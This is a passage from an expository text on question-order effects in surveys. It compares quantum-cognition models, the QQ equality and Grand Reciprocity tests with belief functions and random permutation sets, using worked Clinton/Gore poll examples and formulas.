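Exchanging P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so agreement is equally probable in both orders, and so is disagreement. The calculation doesn't use the angles or the person's initial opinion. It also covers larger models, where an answer corresponds to a plane or a higher-dimensional space instead of a single axis. The equality can therefore be tested without fitting any parameters, whereas Busemeyer and colleagues fitted an interference angle in the face experiments.

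### The QQ equality in surveys

In the Clinton and Gore poll, the two answers differed for 22.1 per cent of people in one order and 22.5 per cent in the other. The match is close, but with only about 500 people in each group, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about five points. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) provide stronger evidence in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 people, and two laboratory experiments, and it held closely across the whole collection.

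The collection is less varied than its size suggests, since 26 of the surveys ask about the president's performance and the state of the country, and another 15 about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. It also omits one of the four Gallup polls, the one on Rose and Jackson, which violates the equality. Wang and Busemeyer attribute the violation to the background information that interviewers gave about each player, which meant that the preceding question was not the only thing that changed people's state of mind. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that we could count the background information as part of each question. The poll would then consist of two longer questions in two orders, and the equality should hold.

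Even where the equality holds, it doesn't show that people's opinions follow quantum rules. Kang proves that an ordinary process of repetition satisfies it exactly. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question afresh. If u and v are the rates of "yes" to the two questions in first position, the probability that the answers differ is

(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v],

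which is the same in both orders. With r = 0.42, the second-position rates are about 58 per cent for Clinton and 60 per cent for Gore, very close to the poll.

This simple version predicts that 29 per cent of people will give two different answers, more than the observed 22 per cent. The figure could be lower if some people trust politicians more than others. Kang proves that mixing different kinds of people preserves the equality, as long as the mixture is the same in both orders. But even in a mixed population, repetition always shifts the two rates by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it can't explain the polls in which both rates rose or both fell. Wang and colleagues also considered a repetition model, which implies that order effects grow with the difference between the two first-position rates, but the correlation in their data was only 0.04.

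Moreira and Wichert make a different objection to the word "quantum". They obtain the same results from a classical model that also uses projections, because the calculation doesn't involve interference. The order effects arise because answering changes the person's state, and a theory can include this change without using amplitudes.

### Where the simple quantum models fail

The model with one axis per answer makes stronger predictions than the QQ equality. After a person says yes to Clinton, the arrow lies along that axis, and the probability of a yes to Gore depends only on the angle between the two "yes" axes. The same angle determines the probability of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore, and of a no to either after a no to the other. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, call the resulting conditions the Grand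 Reciprocity equations:

P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no).

The Clinton and Gore poll shows how demanding these conditions are. If half the people call Clinton honest and c is the common value of the four probabilities, the proportion who then call Gore honest must be 0.5c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5, whatever the angle, but the poll found 60 per cent.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues applied the equations to the 72 data sets that had supported the QQ equality. For each data set, they ran six tests comparing the four conditional frequencies in pairs, and corrected for multiple testing. In 65 of the 72 data sets at least one test failed, and the median number of failures was four. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so an ordinary probability model can account for them as well. The simplest quantum model therefore fails in every one of these data sets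 that has a significant order effect.

This doesn't refute the larger models, in which answers correspond to planes or higher-dimensional spaces. Wang and Busemeyer had always allowed for these. In such a model, two people who both say yes to Clinton may still be in different states, so the equations no longer follow. But the larger models have more parameters to fit. Many of their supporters assume that every broad answer combines several elementary ones. If so, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest, researchers could test the models by identifying questions with elementary answers and applying the equations to those. Blutner and beim Graben, who favour the quantum approach, warn in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) that its extra parameters may fit the data without explaining them.

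Another difficulty arises when the pollster repeats the first question. In the example with axes 30 degrees apart, a person who says yes to Clinton and then answers the Gore question has a probability of only 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 of saying yes to Clinton again. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that, for some questions, people will repeat their earlier answer, and that standard quantum theory can't account for both this repetition and an order effect.

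Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 people about 12 sets of issues, returning to the opening question each time. They report that the results support the quantum prediction that the repeated answer becomes uncertain. However, we should also expect answers to change if the intervening question acts as a reminder, so the changes don't favour the quantum account over Dempster's rule. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, allow a wider class of operations so that a model can combine order effects with repeated answers. Kang points out that some models in this class violate the QQ equality, so the approach as a whole no longer predicts it.

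### Putting the order of asking into the frame

A supporter of belief functions could reply that the frame with four possibilities should also include the order of the questions, because the answers depend on it. The frame then has eight possibilities, one for each combination of an order, an answer about Clinton and an answer about Gore. "Yes to Clinton when Clinton comes first" and "yes to Clinton when Gore comes first" are now different events, so they can have different pignistic probabilities.

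This removes the contradiction with the polls but leaves no predictions about them. Each order has four possible pairs of answers, whose frequencies add up to one, so the two question orders give six independent frequencies. Placing mass on single elements of the larger frame can match any six. The simplest quantum model has only three adjustable numbers, and the QQ equality alone reduces the six to five. Leaving some mass undivided among several pairs makes the belief function even more flexible, because four pairs form 15 non-empty sets, which gives 14 free masses for each order and 28 in total.

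The theory of belief functions does not imply the QQ equality. One could require the masses to satisfy it, but only on the basis of the surveys. Kang's repetition process is more informative because it specifies how one answer affects the next. Adding it to a belief function would produce predictions, but they would come from the process rather than the belief function.

Smets's betting frame can produce order effects in a different way. Suppose people believe only that at least one of the two men is honest, so all the mass is on a set of three possibilities. If the question about Clinton comes first and they list only "Clinton is honest" and "Clinton isn't honest", BetP gives each 1/2. If it comes second, they may have both men in mind and list all four combinations. Clinton is honest in two of the three that remain possible, so the probability that he is honest rises to 2/3.

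By symmetry, Gore's rating also rises when he comes second. If people believe instead that at most one of the men is honest, both ratings fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If they believe that Clinton is honest whenever Gore is, Clinton's rating rises to 2/3 and Gore's falls to 1/3. A change of betting frame can thus produce shifts in any direction, and we can't use it to predict which shift a poll will find without independent evidence about people's masses and the lists they use.

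### Ranked focal sets

In 2022 Yong Deng, whose entropy measure He and Jiang used, introduced random permutation sets, which extend belief functions by assigning mass to ordered lists instead of sets. With two possibilities, a and b, there are four non-empty lists: (a), (b), (a, b) and (b, a). With three possibilities there are 15, and with ten there are 9,864,100, compared with 1,023 non-empty sets for the same ten.

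Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set*, distinguish two ways to interpret a list. It may record an observed sequence, as when radar detects a formation of aircraft. It may also represent a leaning, in which case mass on (a, b) supports "a or b" but favours a if a decision has to be made before more evidence arrives. The ranking then affects only the decision, not the mass on the set {a, b} at the credal level.

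Let a and b be the identical twins, one of whom left the building, and suppose the evidence leads to these masses:

| List | Mass | BetP share of a | BetP share of b | Ordered share of a | Ordered share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (a, b) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (b, a) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

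To compute BetP, we must first ignore the rankings, which merges (a, b) and (b, a) into the set {a, b} with mass 0.7. Dividing this mass equally between a and b leaves b more probable than a. Swapping the masses of (a, b) and (b, a) would not change BetP.

### The ordered probability transformation

The last two columns use the ordered probability transformation, which Xu, Zhan and Deng (2024) describe in *Reliability Assessment of Information Sources Based on Random Permutation Set*. A list with one element gives it the whole mass. For a longer list, we cross out the last element and divide the mass equally among the rest. If μ(L) is the mass of list L and |L| its length,

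OPT(x) = μ((x)) + Σ μ(L) / (|L| − 1), over all longer lists L that contain x but don't end with it.

In the example, a receives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and b receives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the leaning reverses the choice based on BetP.

Smets's argument for equal shares doesn't exclude this rule. Swapping the names a and b leaves the set {a, b} unchanged but turns the list (a, b) into a different list, (b, a), so anonymity no longer requires a and b to get 1/2 each. A linear rule for lists can give any fixed share to each rank, so the shares need a separate justification.

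The zero share for the last element is hard to justify. If all the mass is on (a, b), the evidence leans towards a but hasn't ruled out b. Yet the transformation assigns a probability of 1 to a, however slight the leaning, just as it would if a were proven. A person who used it for betting would therefore bet against b at any odds.

Adding an unlikely suspect to the list can also make another suspect much more probable. Suppose someone extends (a, b) to (a, b, c) because a third suspect is just possible but less likely than the twins. The mass now divides equally between a and b, so a falls from 1 to 1/2 and b rises from 0 to 1/2. The transformation also gives the same result for (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), although their top choices differ.

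Xu and colleagues propose an alternative that gives every rank a positive share. The share of the element at position k is proportional to

e^(−kλ/(1 − λ)),

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Setting λ to 0 gives equal shares, and hence BetP. With their default of 0.67, the first element of a pair receives about 88 per cent of the mass and the second about 12 per cent. For a list of three, the shares are about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. The twins' probabilities become about 0.57 for a and 0.43 for b. This avoids certainty and the sudden jumps, but a leaning specifies only a direction, and λ has to supply its strength.

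The ranking also needs its own evidence. Xu and colleagues start from an ordinary mass function and derive the rankings from BetP, dividing the mass of {a, b} between the two lists in the ratio BetP(a) to BetP(b). With masses of 0.1 on {a}, 0.2 on {b} and 0.7 on {a, b}, the list (a, b) would receive 0.315 and (b, a) 0.385. Their transformation would then raise b's probability from 0.55 to about 0.58 without any new evidence, because the support for b alone is counted once in its own mass and again in the ranking.

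Xu and colleagues tested their full method on six classification data sets. On average it classified 88.1 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 82.4 per cent for standard belief-function classification and 87.4 per cent for logistic regression. Most of its lead over the standard method comes from one data set on credit-card clients, where it scored 80.2 per cent and the standard method 54.2 per cent. The full method also weights each source by how much it helped with the training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

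### Comparing two rankings

Rankings may be more useful for detecting disagreement between sources. Suppose one source puts all its mass on (a, b) and another puts all its mass on (b, a). If order is ignored, both put all their mass on the set {a, b}, so they have the same BetP, and the usual measure of conflict, the mass that Dempster's rule would assign to the empty set, is zero. Cheng and Deng (2025), in *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets*, instead compare the top element of each list, then the top two, and so on, and average the proportions that don't match. For (a, b) and (b, a), the top elements differ but the top two are the same set, so the conflict is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

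The measure also treats vagueness as conflict. It gives 0.25 for (a) and (a, b), although a source that is sure of a doesn't contradict one that leans towards a without excluding b. An analyst who used the measure to decide which sources to trust less could penalize a source merely for being cautious.

The distance measure of Cheng and colleagues works similarly. At each depth, it divides the number of elements the two lists share down to that depth by the number that appear in either. The average of these ratios is the similarity s, and when each source puts all its mass on one list, the distance is √(1 − s). For (a, b) and (b, a), s = 0.5 and the distance is about 0.71.

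| Lists | Similarity at depths 1, 2 and 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) and (a, b, c) | 1, 1, 2/3 | 0.33 |
| (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) | 0, 1/3, 1 | 0.75 |
| (a, b) and (c, a, b) | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.82 |

Adding c to the end of (a, b) makes little difference, while adding it to the front makes a large one. This is reasonable if the lists represent leanings. Cheng and colleagues argue that if the lists record observed sequences, both additions should count equally, because a still comes before b. They also found that, with three or more possibilities, their formula no longer meets all the mathematical requirements for a distance, and they correct it.

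### Why rankings don't explain the polls

A ranking inside a focal set describes which answer a person leans towards, but doesn't explain why that should depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a respondent's mass is on the list (honest, not honest) for Clinton. If each rank gets a fixed share, "honest" has the same probability whether the Gore question comes before or after. To get 50 per cent in one position and 57 per cent in the other, the lists or their masses would have to change when people hear about Gore first, and the ranking doesn't determine that change.

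The result of combining ranked evidence can depend on the order of the sources. *Repeatable Random Permutation Set* (2022) describes two versions of Dempster's rule for lists: one keeps the left source's ranking and the other keeps the right's. If the left source is (a, b) and the right source is (b, a), the left version gives (a, b) and the right version gives (b, a). The ordered probability transformation then makes a certain under one version and b certain under the other. BetP is 1/2 for each element under both versions, because they assign the same masses to sets once we ignore the rankings.

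The left version could describe people who stick to their first impression, and the right version people who follow the latest one. But the analyst chooses which version to use, and a pollster's question about Gore doesn't come with a ranking of the possible answers about Clinton. A model of the polls would have to specify the ranking each question brings to mind and explain why both rates rose in one poll and fell in another.
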